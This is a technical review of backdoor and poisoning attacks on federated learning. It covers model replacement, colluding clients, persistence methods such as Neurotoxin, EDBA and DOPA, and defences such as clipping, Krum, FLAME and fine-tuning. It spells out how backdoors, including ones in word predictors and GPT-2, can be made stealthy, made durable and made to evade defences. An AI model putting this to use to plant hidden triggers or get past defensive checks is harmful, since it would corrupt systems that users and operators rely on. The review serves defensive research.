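The CIFAR-10 figure was measured on altered copies of only three photographs. Only the attacker had training images with the backdoor feature. Depending on the backdoor, the attacker trained on 27 green cars, 18 cars with racing stripes or 9 cars in front of striped walls, leaving three photographs of each kind for the test. If the copies of one photograph behave alike, the test amounts to three successes out of three, which is compatible with a true success rate as low as 37% at the 95% confidence level. The result shows that the backdoor worked on pictures outside the attacker's training set, but is weak evidence that it would work on nearly every green car.

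An attacker who controls more clients gets more chances to take part in training. On CIFAR-10, model replacement with 1% of the clients matched the average backdoor accuracy that data poisoning reached with 20%. With 100 clients, 1% is a single client, which the server selects in about ten of the 100 rounds. Data poisoning used 20 clients, and the server selected two of them per round on average.

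In word prediction, model replacement by 0.01% of the clients, or about eight, was enough for an average backdoor accuracy of 50% over 100 rounds. The paper is inconsistent about how many data poisoners would have the same effect, giving 400 in the introduction and 2.5% of the clients, or about 2,000, in the results section. Model replacement therefore needed either 50 or 250 times fewer clients, depending on which figure is right.

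Bagdasaryan and colleagues also planted ten word-prediction backdoors with one update. Each reached at least 90% accuracy immediately, and main-task accuracy fell by less than 1%. They call this drop negligible because the accuracy curve fluctuates anyway. But their word predictor is right only about 19% of the time even without an attack, so if the 1% refers to percentage points, a full one-point loss would remove about one in nineteen of its correct predictions.

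Pixel triggers were harder to add without side effects. The attacker needed 20,000 ordinary images to train $X$, two fifths of the CIFAR-10 training set. With fewer, the model overfitted and labelled most inputs "bird", which would have ruined its benign accuracy. An attacker with little clean data may therefore have to accept a noticeable drop in benign accuracy.

### Why benign accuracy can hide the attack

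Suppose that targeted inputs make up a share $p$ of the test set and that the attack misclassifies all of them. Let $a_T$ be the clean model's accuracy on the targeted inputs. Let $a_O$ be its accuracy on all other inputs, and $a_O'$ the attacked model's accuracy on those. Then benign accuracy falls by

$$p\,a_T + (1-p)(a_O - a_O').$$

The first term is the benign accuracy lost directly to the backdoor, and it is at most $p$ because $a_T$ is at most 1. The second term is the accuracy lost on everything else as a side effect, and it is negative if the attack improves the model.

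Suppose a test set has 10,000 road signs, 150 of which have a certain sticker, and the attacker wants the model to misread these 150. The clean model classifies 140 of them correctly, along with 9,660 of the other 9,850, so its accuracy is 98.0%. If the attack makes the model wrong on all 150 and changes nothing else, accuracy falls to 96.6%. This fall of 1.4 points is just under the limit of $p$ = 1.5%. If the operator measured 95.6% instead, the extra point would have to be a side effect, equal to 100 more errors on signs without stickers.

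For green cars, the direct loss in benign accuracy is at most 0.05 points, or about five of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, if green cars are as common in the test set as in the whole dataset. This is smaller than the sampling error, which is about 0.4 points for an accuracy of 77% on 10,000 images. With an added trigger, $p$ is zero and only the second term remains.

A semantic backdoor that barely lowers test accuracy also does little harm on inputs that resemble the test set. If it causes five errors in 10,000 test images, it causes about five in 10,000 similar pictures from users. But users may take different kinds of pictures. If the taxis in one city are green and 2% of the pictures taken there show one, the same backdoor causes up to 200 errors per 10,000 pictures there.

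### Inputs too rare to appear in the test set

*Attack of the Tails* (2020) introduced *edge-case backdoors*, which exploit that gap between the test set and real use. They target inputs that look easy to classify but are unlikely to occur in either the training or the test data. The paper reports that a carefully tuned attack can plant such backdoors in models for image classification, text recognition, text prediction and sentiment analysis.

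Both terms of the formula are smaller when ordinary inputs are rare in the region the backdoor targets. The direct loss of accuracy is negligible because $p$ is close to zero. Side effects should also be small, because in the theory for central training a backdoor necessarily reduces accuracy only if such inputs are fairly common.

The errors may still affect real people. *Attack of the Tails* warns of serious consequences for fairness, probably because an average can hide errors concentrated in a small group. If one small group of users produces most of the rare inputs, its members can regularly receive wrong answers while overall accuracy stays the same.

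Two theoretical results in the paper suggest that better testing will not solve the problem in general. First, a model robust to backdoors would also be robust to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make an ordinary model misclassify them. Nobody knew how to guarantee that kind of robustness when the paper appeared. Second, a procedure that runs in polynomial time, or that relies on the model's outputs and gradients, is unlikely to detect a backdoor. Both results concern the general case, so a particular backdoor may still be easy to find.

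### Splitting the trigger among colluders

Xie, Huang, Chen and Li proposed the distributed backdoor attack (DBA) in 2020. In their image experiments, four of 100 clients each trained on one piece of a trigger. They reported that this worked better than one attacker using the whole trigger, and many later papers repeated the claim.

Lian and colleagues point out that comparing four attackers who split a trigger with one who uses the whole trigger changes both the form of the trigger and the number of poisoned updates. None of the nineteen studies of coordinated backdoors that they reviewed compared a split trigger with the same attackers using the whole one.

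They therefore ran both versions with identical clients, data and selection of clients, as part of 875 training runs. In the main experiments, 100 clients had data split at $\alpha = 0.5$, and the server selected ten per round for 200 rounds. The attackers did not enlarge their updates. The trigger consisted of four short bars placed close together in one corner. At the end of the 200 rounds, average attack success over five runs was:

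| Dataset and network | One attacker, whole trigger | Four attackers, whole trigger | Four attackers, one piece each |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 51.5% | 87.0% | 86.4% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | 46.3% | 81.1% | 75.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | 29.9% | 94.4% | 40.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST, fully connected | 63.9% | 97.8% | 99.4% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 41.5% | 92.0% | 36.0% |
| MNIST, fully connected | 86.7% | 99.3% | 100.0% |

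Increasing the number of attackers from one to four raised attack success in every run, as expected from the mixed loss, in which four attackers have four times the weight of one. Splitting the trigger made little difference on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and lowered attack success with VGG-11.

The large losses on the two small convolutional networks occurred because Lian and colleagues had chosen the amount of local training to suit the whole trigger, and the pieces of the split trigger often needed more. When they used the best amount for each version, the split trigger did slightly better than the whole one on both datasets.

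The placement of the trigger's pieces matters more than splitting the trigger. When Lian and colleagues moved the bars to the four corners of the image, the split trigger beat the whole one by 7.1 points on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and by 5.8 points with VGG-11. They do not know whether the gain comes from the distance between the pieces or from their position in the corners.

They also tested single pieces. In models trained on pieces, the best single piece typically achieved 86% of the whole trigger's success rate, compared with 19% in models trained on the whole trigger. The colluders had in effect planted several weaker backdoors. One might expect a model that reacts to a single short bar to misfire on ordinary pictures that happen to contain one. The benign accuracies give no sign of this. In the CIFAR-10 runs with ResNet-18 and the bars close together, the two versions compare as follows:

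| Four attackers | Benign accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Whole trigger | 85.7% | 87.0% |
| One piece each | 85.9% | 86.4% |

These pairs show that splitting the trigger does not reduce benign accuracy, but they compare one attacked model with another, so they do not measure how much the attack itself reduces it.

Lian and colleagues also reproduced DBA's original schedule, in which the attackers scale up their updates enough to replace the global model and inject them one after another. Every version, including the one with a single attacker, reached an attack success rate between 90% and 98% right after the last injection. Dividing the trigger therefore adds little to immediate attack success once an update replaces the global model.

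### Colluders with different targets

When colluders share one backdoor, their updates reinforce each other. Liu, Man and colleagues (*Act in Collusion*, 2024, revised 2026) instead gave three compromised clients different triggers and target labels. Each client took part in three attack rounds after the global model had converged, and enlarged its updates as in model replacement. The data were split at $\alpha = 0.8$.

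The three backdoors interfered with each other, and usually only one survived. In the network's final layer, the three clients' updates had cosine similarities between −0.04 and −0.17, so they pointed slightly against one another. Liu and colleagues then had each client also train on a few of the other colluders' poisoned examples, a method they call *backdoor replay*. The total number of poisoned examples per batch stayed the same, and the similarities became positive.

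The results below also include the accuracy of the converged model without an attack. GTSRB is a dataset of German traffic signs in 43 classes, and CIFAR-100 has 100 classes. Attack success is averaged over the three backdoors.

| Dataset | Benign accuracy, no attack | Benign accuracy, no replay | Attack success, no replay | Benign accuracy, replay | Attack success, replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
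| CIFAR-10 | 77% | 69.4% | 37.0% | 73.3% | 96.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 72% | 45.0% | 33.3% | 52.6% | 93.1% |
| GTSRB | 99% | 94.7% | 33.3% | 98.1% | 99.3% |

Averages near 33% mean that one backdoor worked almost perfectly and the other two failed. Replay raised both attack success and benign accuracy on all three datasets, so uncoordinated colluders reduced accuracy more while achieving a weaker attack. Even with replay, the attack lowered benign accuracy by about 4 points on CIFAR-10, 19 on CIFAR-100 and 1 on GTSRB. Because the triggers are added to the images, all of these losses are side effects. An operator who had recorded the accuracy before the attack would almost certainly notice the loss on CIFAR-100.

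Liu and colleagues also varied the amount of poison on CIFAR-100, which gives a direct view of the trade-off between the two accuracies:

| Poisoned share of each attack batch | Benign accuracy | Average attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 53.0% | 37.0% |
| 13% | 53.2% | 78.7% |
| 22% | 52.6% | 93.1% |
| 28% | 52.0% | 94.4% |
| 34% | 48.3% | 97.0% |

Going from 9% to 22% raised attack success by 56 points and lowered benign accuracy by less than half a point. Going from 22% to 34% raised attack success by only 4 more points and lowered benign accuracy by more than 4 points. The trade-off is slight over most of the range and becomes steep only when the attack already works.

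However, benign accuracy is 19 points below the unattacked 72% even in the first row, where two of the three backdoors mostly fail. If the poison itself caused the loss, a small amount should reduce accuracy only slightly. A more likely cause is replacement, where each enlarged update pushes the global model towards one that a single client trained on its own data. With 100 classes, that client may have very few examples of each, so replacement could lower accuracy even without a backdoor. A run in which the colluders send equally enlarged updates trained on clean data would separate the two effects. Lai and colleagues' earlier attack, HNTroj, shows a similar pattern. Its poisoned model had low benign accuracy, and the global model lost about 6 points.

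This may also explain why Bagdasaryan and colleagues found no loss of benign accuracy on CIFAR-10, while Liu and colleagues found a loss of 4 points. The earlier experiment replaced the model once, with one backdoor, whereas the later one involved nine attack rounds by three clients, each with different data and a different goal.

The choice of target labels also affects benign accuracy. With three sets of labels on CIFAR-10, benign accuracy ranged from 68.8% to 73.3%, about 4 to 8 points below the unattacked model, though part of this range may be variation between runs. Average attack success stayed between 96.0% and 97.2%. Liu and colleagues conclude that the choice of labels hardly matters, which is true of attack success but not of benign accuracy.

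There are other reasons to be somewhat cautious about their numbers. The text gives an average attack success above 92% on every dataset, but the average of three repeated runs on CIFAR-100 is 87.8%. On that dataset, a simpler trigger made of small triangles did better than their own less visible one, with benign accuracy of 56.3% against 53.7% and attack success of 99.5% against 87.8%. Some results also appear twice under different headings. The CIFAR-100 figures for the weakest version of their trigger are identical to those for a rival design, and the CIFAR-10 benign accuracies for five trigger positions are the same as those for five trigger strengths. At least some of these entries are probably copying errors, but the broad pattern in the two tables above does not depend on them.

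The backdoors must also remain distinguishable. When Liu and colleagues made the three colluders' triggers overlap heavily but kept their target labels different, one backdoor reached 95.4% and the other two 0%. If the triggers are identical, some conflict is unavoidable because a model gives each input only one label.

Finally, they raised the number of colluders, each with its own backdoor. With up to nine colluders, average attack success stayed at about 90% or higher. With 12 or 15, it dropped to around 80% and benign accuracy fell substantially. With 18, the attack collapsed and the model became almost useless on ordinary inputs as well.

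Liu and colleagues attribute this to the model's limited capacity and to growing conflict between the updates. Conflict seems the more likely cause. Bagdasaryan and colleagues fitted ten backdoors into a word predictor with little loss by training them together in one client, and according to the theory of memorisation capacity, a large model can hold many backdoors without losing accuracy. However, word prediction with a vocabulary of 50,000 words leaves more room for separate targets than image classification with a small set of classes. The experiment by Liu and colleagues also has the weakness that Lian and colleagues found in DBA. Each additional target added another attacker and more enlarged updates, so the damage to benign accuracy may come from the number of replacements rather than the number of backdoors.

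## Whether the backdoor lasts as benign training continues

An attacker may control clients for only part of the training. Once those clients stop taking part, all updates come from benign clients and may overwrite the backdoor, an effect known as *forgetting*. The 40-round result for CollaPois does not show whether a backdoor lasts when only benign clients are training, because the compromised clients may still have been sending updates.

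### How fast benign training removes the backdoor

The one-parameter example needs only a small change to cover forgetting. The benign minimum is at 0, and the attack has moved the parameter to $w_0$. Once the attacker leaves, only the benign slope $hw$ remains, so each gradient step of size $\gamma$ multiplies the parameter by $1-\gamma h$:

$$w_t = (1-\gamma h)^t\,w_0, \qquad t_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 2}{-\ln(1-\gamma h)}.$$

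The half-life $t_{1/2}$ is the number of steps in which the displacement halves. With $\gamma = 0.1$ it depends on the benign curvature as follows:

| Benign curvature $h$ | Steps until the displacement halves |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 69 |
| 0.01 | 693 |
| 0.0005 | 13,863 |
| 0 | never |

With the common weight-decay setting of 0.0005 mentioned earlier, a displacement halves after about 13,900 steps, even in a direction where the loss on benign data is flat.

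Attack success declines less smoothly than the parameter. Suppose again that the label changes at $w = 0.5$. With $h = 0.01$, an attacker with a 5% share leaves the parameter at 0.84, and benign training needs about 519 steps to bring it down to 0.5. Attack success would stay at 100% until then and drop to zero afterward. A level attack success curve is therefore weak evidence that a backdoor is permanent.

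Researchers report backdoor lifetimes in rounds rather than steps, which makes the lifetimes hard to compare across papers. If each client takes ten local steps per round, the half-life at $h = 0.1$ is about seven rounds. If the server then applies only a tenth of the average update, as in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, the half-life rises to about 72 rounds.

A shrinking learning rate also slows forgetting. *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (2025) multiplies the benign learning rate by 0.999 every round, citing earlier work that federated averaging needs a decaying rate to converge. If the rate starts at 0.1 and clients take one step per round, the learning rates over all future rounds sum to only 100. At a curvature of $h = 0.01$, the displacement then takes about 1,180 rounds to halve and never falls below 37% of its starting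 value. Below a curvature of about 0.007, it never halves. Such a backdoor survives because training has almost stopped, even though the benign gradients still point towards removing it.

### Early and late insertion

Bagdasaryan and colleagues used model replacement to plant their "delicious" backdoor at different points in a 10,000-round run. Backdoors planted in the very early rounds faded quickly, while those planted after round 1,000 tended to last a long time. They explain that early updates reflect patterns all clients share, such as frequent words, and so add up to a large combined update, while later updates mostly cancel out.

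The quadratic example doesn't predict this difference, because its half-life is the same at every stage of training. In a real network, however, early training changes the other parameters a lot, and Huang and colleagues found that flat directions stop being flat as the parameters change. The benign loss may therefore soon curve along directions that were flat when an early backdoor was planted.

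How long a backdoor lasted also depended on its trigger. Word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each word, make up 94% of the word predictor's weights, and a client changes only the embeddings of words in its own text. A backdoor with a rare trigger sentence therefore relies partly on weights that benign clients seldom change. Backdoors triggered by common phrases tended to fade sooner, although the one triggered by "like driving" still worked for more than 20 rounds.

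On CIFAR-10, backdoor accuracy fell after the attack and then rose again without further poisoning. Bagdasaryan and colleagues suggest that the attacker, using a low learning rate, had found a backdoored model surrounded by models without the backdoor. Benign training would then have moved the global model first into that surrounding region and later into another region where the backdoor worked. An early drop in backdoor accuracy therefore does not prove that the backdoor is permanently gone.

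Liu, Hu and Shu (2022), in *Assisting Backdoor Federated Learning with Whole Population Knowledge Alignment*, give two reasons why early insertion is weak. Benign updates are still large in the round of the attack, so they dilute the replacement, and large updates in the following rounds then overwrite what remains. They tested this with a pixel trigger on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, where the model began to converge at about round 20. Attack success for ordinary model replacement, averaged over ten rounds from insertion, was:

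| Classes in the whole dataset | $\alpha$ | Inserted in round 11 | Round 16 | Round 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 1 | 95.8% | 97.4% | 95.3% |
| Balanced | 0.1 | 52.9% | 61.3% | 68.4% |
| Imbalanced | 1 | 15.5% | 57.7% | 64.4% |
| Imbalanced | 0.1 | 48.7% | 69.0% | 70.3% |

Early insertion was weaker in three of the four settings but made no clear difference with balanced classes and $\alpha = 1$. The results also varied greatly with the choice of attacking client. The 48.7% in the last row, for example, has a spread of 41 points over ten clients. A ten-round average also cannot show whether a backdoor scored badly because it started weak or because it faded fast.

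Early attacks also lowered benign accuracy more visibly. Accuracy usually dropped suddenly and then recovered, and the drop was larger at $\alpha = 0.1$.

Liu, Hu and Shu then had colluding clients help the main task before the attack by training on data that resembled the whole population's, which made the global model converge faster. When 20% of clients helped, the success rate of a backdoor inserted in round 11 rose from 15.5% to 66.1% in the third setting. Colluders can therefore have a reason to speed up convergence, so unusually good convergence doesn't rule out their presence.

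### Neurotoxin and the choice of parameters

In *Neurotoxin*, Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022) tried to make backdoors last by placing them in parameters that benign clients seldom change, where later updates are less likely to overwrite them. A small number of parameters account for most of the norm of an average benign update, and the attack avoids those.

In terms of the quadratic example, the attacker wants directions with a small $h$. Small benign updates are an imperfect guide to these directions, because the average gradient at the benign minimum is zero whatever the curvature. The method probably works because gradients from individual batches still tend to be larger where the curvature is high. However, when the attack avoided too many parameters, its backdoors faded sooner than ordinary ones, in one case after a single round.

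They measured the *lifespan* of a backdoor, the number of rounds after the last attack until backdoor accuracy falls below a threshold, usually 50%. (Their printed formula instead picks the last round above the threshold, which gives a longer lifespan if the backdoor recovers.) The main task was word prediction on Reddit posts with 8,000 clients, ten of them selected per round. One compromised client took part in each attack round, and the server clipped all updates. For three sets of trigger sentences, the lifespans in rounds were:

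| Rounds attacked | Ordinary, set 1 | Ordinary, set 2 | Ordinary, set 3 | Neurotoxin, set 1 | Neurotoxin, set 2 | Neurotoxin, set 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 11 | 17 | 18 | 67 | 70 | 54 |
| 60 | 18 | 25 | 63 | 110 | 105 | 147 |
| 80 | 44 | 78 | 124 | 197 | 123 | 235 |
| 100 | 55 | 108 | 159 | 235 | 173 | 173 |

Neurotoxin's backdoors lasted three to six times as long as ordinary ones after 40 rounds of attack, but only 1.1 to 4.3 times as long after 100. Ordinary backdoors also lasted longer after longer attacks. Every backdoor in the table still fell below the threshold within 235 rounds.

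Image backdoors lasted longer. When the attacker relabelled pictures of one class as another, Neurotoxin raised the backdoor's lifespan from 116 to 279 rounds on CIFAR-10 and from 943 to 1,723 on CIFAR-100. Zhang, Panda and colleagues point out that each benign client has fewer pictures of the affected class on CIFAR-100, so benign updates are less likely to correct the error. When the target was an unusual style of handwritten digit, the backdoor stayed above the threshold for thousands of rounds, and the team could not determine its lifespan.

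GPT-2, a language model with about 120 million parameters, also retained far more backdoor accuracy than the smaller word predictor after 40 rounds of attack on each. This is consistent with the idea that large networks have more flat directions. But the attack began at round 0 for GPT-2 and at round 2,000 for the smaller network, so size may not explain the whole difference.

The loss in benign accuracy differed by task. On Reddit, the word predictor lost less than 0.4 points from a starting accuracy of 16.65%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 67.5% to 65.2% during the ordinary attack and to 62.3% during Neurotoxin, then reached 77% to 78% by the time the backdoors had faded. The model had evidently not converged when the attack began, so it might have improved over the same rounds without an attack, and the attacks could have reduced accuracy by more than the measured 2 and 5 points. Zhang,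 Panda and colleagues say that Neurotoxin affects benign accuracy no more than the ordinary attack does, but in this experiment it lowered accuracy by almost 3 points more.

### EDBA and DOPA

Two attacks from 2025 adapt the trigger to the model instead of fixing it in advance. One is EDBA, which Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) present in *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*. It searches for triggers that greatly change the model's output when added to an input. Wang and colleagues argue that this separates the backdoor from the main task, so benign updates interfere with it less.

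Their test of durability used CIFAR-10 with $\alpha = 0.5$ and 200 clients, ten of them selected per round. The researchers let compromised clients take part for 400 rounds, then removed them. The server used FLAME, a defence that groups similar updates, clips them and adds noise. Backdoor accuracy remained high, and they say it was stable for more than 1,000 rounds. If that count starts at round 1, it covers only about 600 rounds after the compromised clients were removed.

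The paper gives no exact attack success rate or benign accuracy for this run. In a separate comparison under FLAME, EDBA reached 100% attack success and 93.59% benign accuracy. A simpler attack failed, with 9% success, and left benign accuracy at 93.84%. The 0.25-point difference suggests that EDBA lowers benign accuracy only slightly, but both models were attacked, so the comparison has no clean baseline.

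Wang, Wang and colleagues also conclude that once enough clients are compromised, the backdoor becomes "effectively irreversible". They base this on runs in which 10% to 25% of clients were compromised and the attackers stayed in the pool throughout training. Such runs can show that benign updates fail to outweigh continuing attacks, but not whether the backdoor lasts after the attacks end.

*DOPA* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested a weaker attacker, who controlled one client out of 100. Training resumed from a clean, trained model, and the attack lasted for the first 50 rounds. The server selected ten clients per round, so the compromised client took part about five times. DOPA searches for a trigger that works on several simulated versions of the model, so that the trigger keeps working as training changes the global model.

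With federated averaging and $\alpha = 0.9$, DOPA's attack success rate on CIFAR-10 was 100%. Neurotoxin reached only 0.76% under the same conditions, which is less surprising given that its original tests used at least 40 poisoned updates. DOPA also reached 99.99% at $\alpha = 0.1$, and 77.98% on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes.

These figures are averages over rounds 51 to 60, immediately after the attack. In the quadratic example, suppose the attack leaves the parameter at 1 and clients take one step of size 0.1 per round. The backdoor would still work after ten rounds at any benign curvature below about 0.67, so the average could not show whether the backdoor was permanent or had a half-life of 11 rounds.

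Qin and colleagues also followed the model for 2,000 rounds, which is much better evidence. Attack success stayed close to 100% throughout under two robust aggregation rules, and the attack worked for up to 1,200 rounds under the trimmed mean. In the quadratic example, a backdoor can still work 1,950 rounds after the attack only if the benign curvature is below about 0.0036.

Each attacked run was compared with an unattacked run from the same starting model to measure the attack's effect on benign accuracy. With federated averaging, the attack raised average accuracy by 0.10 points on CIFAR-10 and lowered it by 0.18 points on Tiny-ImageNet. This comparison covers only the 50 rounds of the attack, so it does not show whether the backdoor reduced benign accuracy later.

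The main results of the two attacks on CIFAR-10 are:

| | Clients | Rounds attacked | Rounds observed afterwards | Attack success | Change in benign accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDBA | 200 | 400 | about 600 to over 1,000 | high, no figure given | no figure given |
| DOPA, headline result | 100 | 50 | 10 | 100% | +0.10 points during the attack |
| DOPA, long run | 100 | 50 | 1,950 | close to 100% under two defences | no figure given |

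Part of DOPA's persistence may not come from a learned backdoor. Qin and colleagues applied a finished trigger to a model that had never received a poisoned update, and it still produced the attacker's label 50.38% of the time on CIFAR-10. The trigger evidently exploits weaknesses that ordinary training creates, so there is no reason to expect benign updates to remove them. By Neurotoxin's 50% threshold, this clean model would count as having a live backdoor. Poisoning still contributed, since the full attack reached 100% on CIFAR-10 and the effect on the clean model was weak on Tiny-ImageNet. EDBA also fits its trigger to the model, but its evaluation does not test the trigger on a clean model.

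### What would show that a backdoor is permanent

If a run ends while the backdoor still works, it gives only a lower limit on the backdoor's lifetime. In *SPA* (2025), three malicious clients attacked between rounds 2,000 and 2,100, and attack success stayed above 90% for more than 900 rounds. The backdoor still worked when training ended at round 3,000. The attack also came late in training, when backdoors tend to last longer.

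The choice of threshold changes the reported lifetime too. *STAIN-FL* (2026) counts the rounds until attack success settles below 25%, a lower threshold than Neurotoxin's. In its tests with federated averaging, occasional attacks lowered benign accuracy by 1.66% on average and continuous attacks by 7.51%, so attacking continuously to offset forgetting may reduce benign accuracy more.

A stronger experiment would remove every compromised client and keep the benign learning rate high enough for the model to still change. It would track the probability the model assigns to the attacker's label as well as the predicted label, because the probability can fall for hundreds of rounds before attack success changes. A steady decline would help estimate how much longer the backdoor will last, while a long plateau would make permanence more plausible. Comparison with an unattacked run using the same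 clients and random choices would show the loss of benign accuracy over the whole period. Testing the trigger on the unattacked model would show how much of the trigger's success required poisoning. The experiment would also need several random seeds, since Qin and colleagues used only one for all their attack experiments.

Even then, the result would hold only for the benign data used in the experiment. In the word predictor, a backdoor can be stored in the embedding of a word that no benign client uses. Benign updates to that embedding are exactly zero, so without weight decay, benign training leaves it unchanged. The backdoor may start to fade as soon as a new user types that word.

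## Experiments with a defence and what it costs in accuracy

Benign training can gradually weaken a backdoor, but a server can also limit or discard suspicious updates before averaging, or repair the global model afterwards. Both defences can lower benign accuracy even when every client is honest. The accuracy lost to a defence is therefore the difference between two runs without an attack, one with the defence and one without. Many papers report only attacked runs, where a defence can seem to raise accuracy because it also blocks some of the attack's damage.

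### How the main defences work

Norm clipping divides an update $\Delta$ by $\max(1, \|\Delta\|/M)$, where $M$ is the length limit. This reduces what the model learns from an honest client whose unusual data produce a long update. If $M$ is smaller than the length of most benign updates, the model learns more slowly overall.

The server may then add random noise to every parameter. In a model with a million parameters, noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 has a total length of about 1, but it moves the model by only about 0.001 in any one direction. This can hide a small push towards a backdoor in a single round. But if compromised clients push by 0.001 in the same direction for 100 rounds, they move the model by 0.1, while the noise in that direction typically adds up to only 0.01 because its sign changes at random. Stronger noise hides larger pushes but also disturbs the parameters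 the main task uses.

Krum applies only the update with the smallest total distance to its nearest neighbours, so with 20 clients the server discards 19 updates in every round. If the clients have similar data, the random error in one update is about $\sqrt{20} \approx 4.5$ times the error in an average of 20. If their data differ, each round also pulls the model towards a single client's mix of classes. Multi-Krum reduces both problems by averaging several of the updates with the smallest total distances.

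*Median-of-means* averages the updates in random groups, as bucketing does, and takes the median of the group averages for each parameter. An extreme update distorts only its own group's average, but it can still shift the median. If three groups average 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and an attacker pushes the first far above the others, the median moves from 0.2 to 0.3. Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hammer and Anvil*, point out that small shifts in many parameters add up. A shift of 0.0001 in each of 11 million parameters has a total length of 0.33. Like the plain median, median-of-means can also miss what an honest minority contributes.

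FLAME groups updates by direction, discards those outside the main group, clips the rest to the median length and adds noise. Clipping to the median shortens roughly half of the updates in every round, even when nobody attacks. The grouping may also discard updates from honest clients whose data differ from the majority's.

Fine-tuning trains the averaged model further on clean examples that the server holds. In the one-parameter example, this is just more benign training, so it has no effect in a flat direction. A high learning rate can move the model further from the backdoor, but it can also erase what the model learned from the clients. Fenaux and colleagues started from a fine-tuning method for central training whose first phase uses a high rate. The method often destroyed the model's weights, so they limited the length of the gradients. Fine-tuning on a small clean dataset also risks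 overfitting.

### The dispute over clipping

Sun and colleagues found in 2019 that clipping was enough to stop the backdoor in their setting. They trained a digit classifier on handwriting from 3,383 people, with about 100 images per person and 30 clients per round. The attacker wanted the model to read 7s written by 30 particular people as 1s. One compromised client took part in every round, which corresponds to 3.3% of all clients, and it knew the clipping limit. A limit of 5 did not stop the attack, but a limit of 3 did, with almost no effect on benign accuracy. Keeping the limit at 5 and adding a little noise also weakened the backdoor without hurting overall performance much.

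Clipping cost so little here because it hardly affected honest clients. In most rounds, 90% of the benign updates were shorter than 2.

A clipping limit slows an attacker but does not necessarily stop them. With equal weights, an update of length 3 moves the average of 30 clients by 0.1 per round. If nothing reverses that movement, it reaches 10 after 100 rounds. But in this experiment, benign clients could hold correctly labelled examples of the targeted 7s, so their training counteracted the attack. Sun and colleagues give this as one reason the attack became harder as they targeted more writers.

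*Attack of the Tails: Yes, You Really Can Backdoor Federated Learning* (2020) describes edge-case backdoors, which target inputs so rare that benign clients seldom have examples to correct the error. These backdoors got past clipping, as did later attacks including Neurotoxin and CollaPois.

Fenaux and colleagues report the clearest result against clipping. On CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, one compromised client achieved 90.49% attack success under clipping, with benign accuracy at 87.93%. With eight compromised clients, attack success was 99.97% and benign accuracy was 86.30%. They found that a clipping limit small enough to stop even one compromised client would greatly reduce accuracy.

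One client in 20 is 5%, not far above the 3.3% in the 2019 experiment, so the number of attackers probably explains little of the difference. The difference more likely depends on whether benign data contradict the backdoor. Clipping can be enough when benign clients hold correctly labelled versions of the targeted inputs. When the backdoor uses an added trigger, benign clients hold no correctly labelled examples containing it, and the attacker's small steps accumulate. The datasets and networks also differed, so a direct test would have to change only the benign clients' examples.

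The later findings are compatible with the 2019 paper's claims. Sun and colleagues wrote that norm bounding "may be a valid defense for current backdoor attacks" and listed stronger attacks that stay within the norm limit, especially ones spread over many rounds, as an open question.

### Large and small deviations

*Hammer and Anvil* offers a theory of why single defences fail. Fenaux and colleagues describe an attack by its *deviation* $\delta$, the distance between the expected average benign update and the expected average malicious update in one round:

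$$\delta = \left\|\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\bar\Delta_{\text{benign}}\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[\bar\Delta_{\text{malicious}}\bigr]\right\|.$$

Filters and robust aggregation (the "anvil") work best against updates with a large deviation $\delta$, because these stand out. Fine-tuning (the "hammer") works best when $\delta$ is small, because a weakly planted backdoor takes little retraining to remove. Suppose a filter stops every attack with $\delta$ above 5 and fine-tuning removes every backdoor with $\delta$ below 3. An attacker who faces only one defence can choose a $\delta$ it doesn't cover, but an attacker who faces both must stay between 3 and 5. If fine-tuning worked up to 5 or beyond, no gap would remain. The paper's conjecture is that some pair of defences leaves no gap.

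The experiments use an unusually well-informed attacker, who knows the aggregation rule and its settings and sees all the benign updates in a round before sending any malicious ones. The compromised clients can also collude. A defence that withstands this attacker should withstand weaker ones, which is also why cryptographers assume that an opponent knows their algorithm.

The table gives the smallest number of compromised clients, out of 20, that broke each defence on CIFAR-10, with averages over three runs. Where even eight did not break a defence, the figures are for eight. *Multi-Metrics* scores updates by two kinds of distance and by direction, then averages the best-scoring 30%.

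| Filter | Clients needed, filter alone | Attack success | Benign accuracy | Clients needed with fine-tuning | Attack success | Benign accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping | 1 | 90.49% | 87.93% | 4 | 67.86% | 83.50% |
| Krum | 1 | 97.34% | 78.85% | more than 8 | 26.87% | 76.03% |
| Median-of-means | 2 | 99.81% | 83.49% | 2 | 84.73% | 79.11% |
| FLAME | 2 | 55.61% | 82.16% | more than 8 | 13.66% | 74.86% |
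| Multi-Metrics | 4 | 98.86% | 76.16% | more than 8 | 35.51% | 79.56% |

Fine-tuning alone failed against one compromised client, with 87.47% attack success and 79.01% accuracy. Krum filtering alone also failed against one, but combining the two limited attack success to 26.87% against eight compromised clients. This is good evidence that filtering and fine-tuning make up for each other's weaknesses.

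The three successful combinations also worked on heterogeneous data with $\alpha = 0.5$, where attack success with eight compromised clients was between 12.63% and 37.89%. Benign accuracy was 3 to 5 points lower than with identically distributed data. On MNIST, attack success was between 11.68% and 37.12%, with accuracy of about 98%. Older attacks that do not adapt to the defence did much worse on CIFAR-10, with success rates of 3% to 4% in every case except model replacement against Krum with fine-tuning, which reached 21.69%.

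The theory does not fit clipping well. Under one of its corollaries, every filter removes all backdoors above some deviation, but clipping never removes an update and only shortens long ones to a limit. If an attack at the limit succeeds, as it did here, one with a larger deviation in the same direction also succeeds, because clipping reduces it to the same update. This may be why clipping with fine-tuning still failed against four compromised clients.

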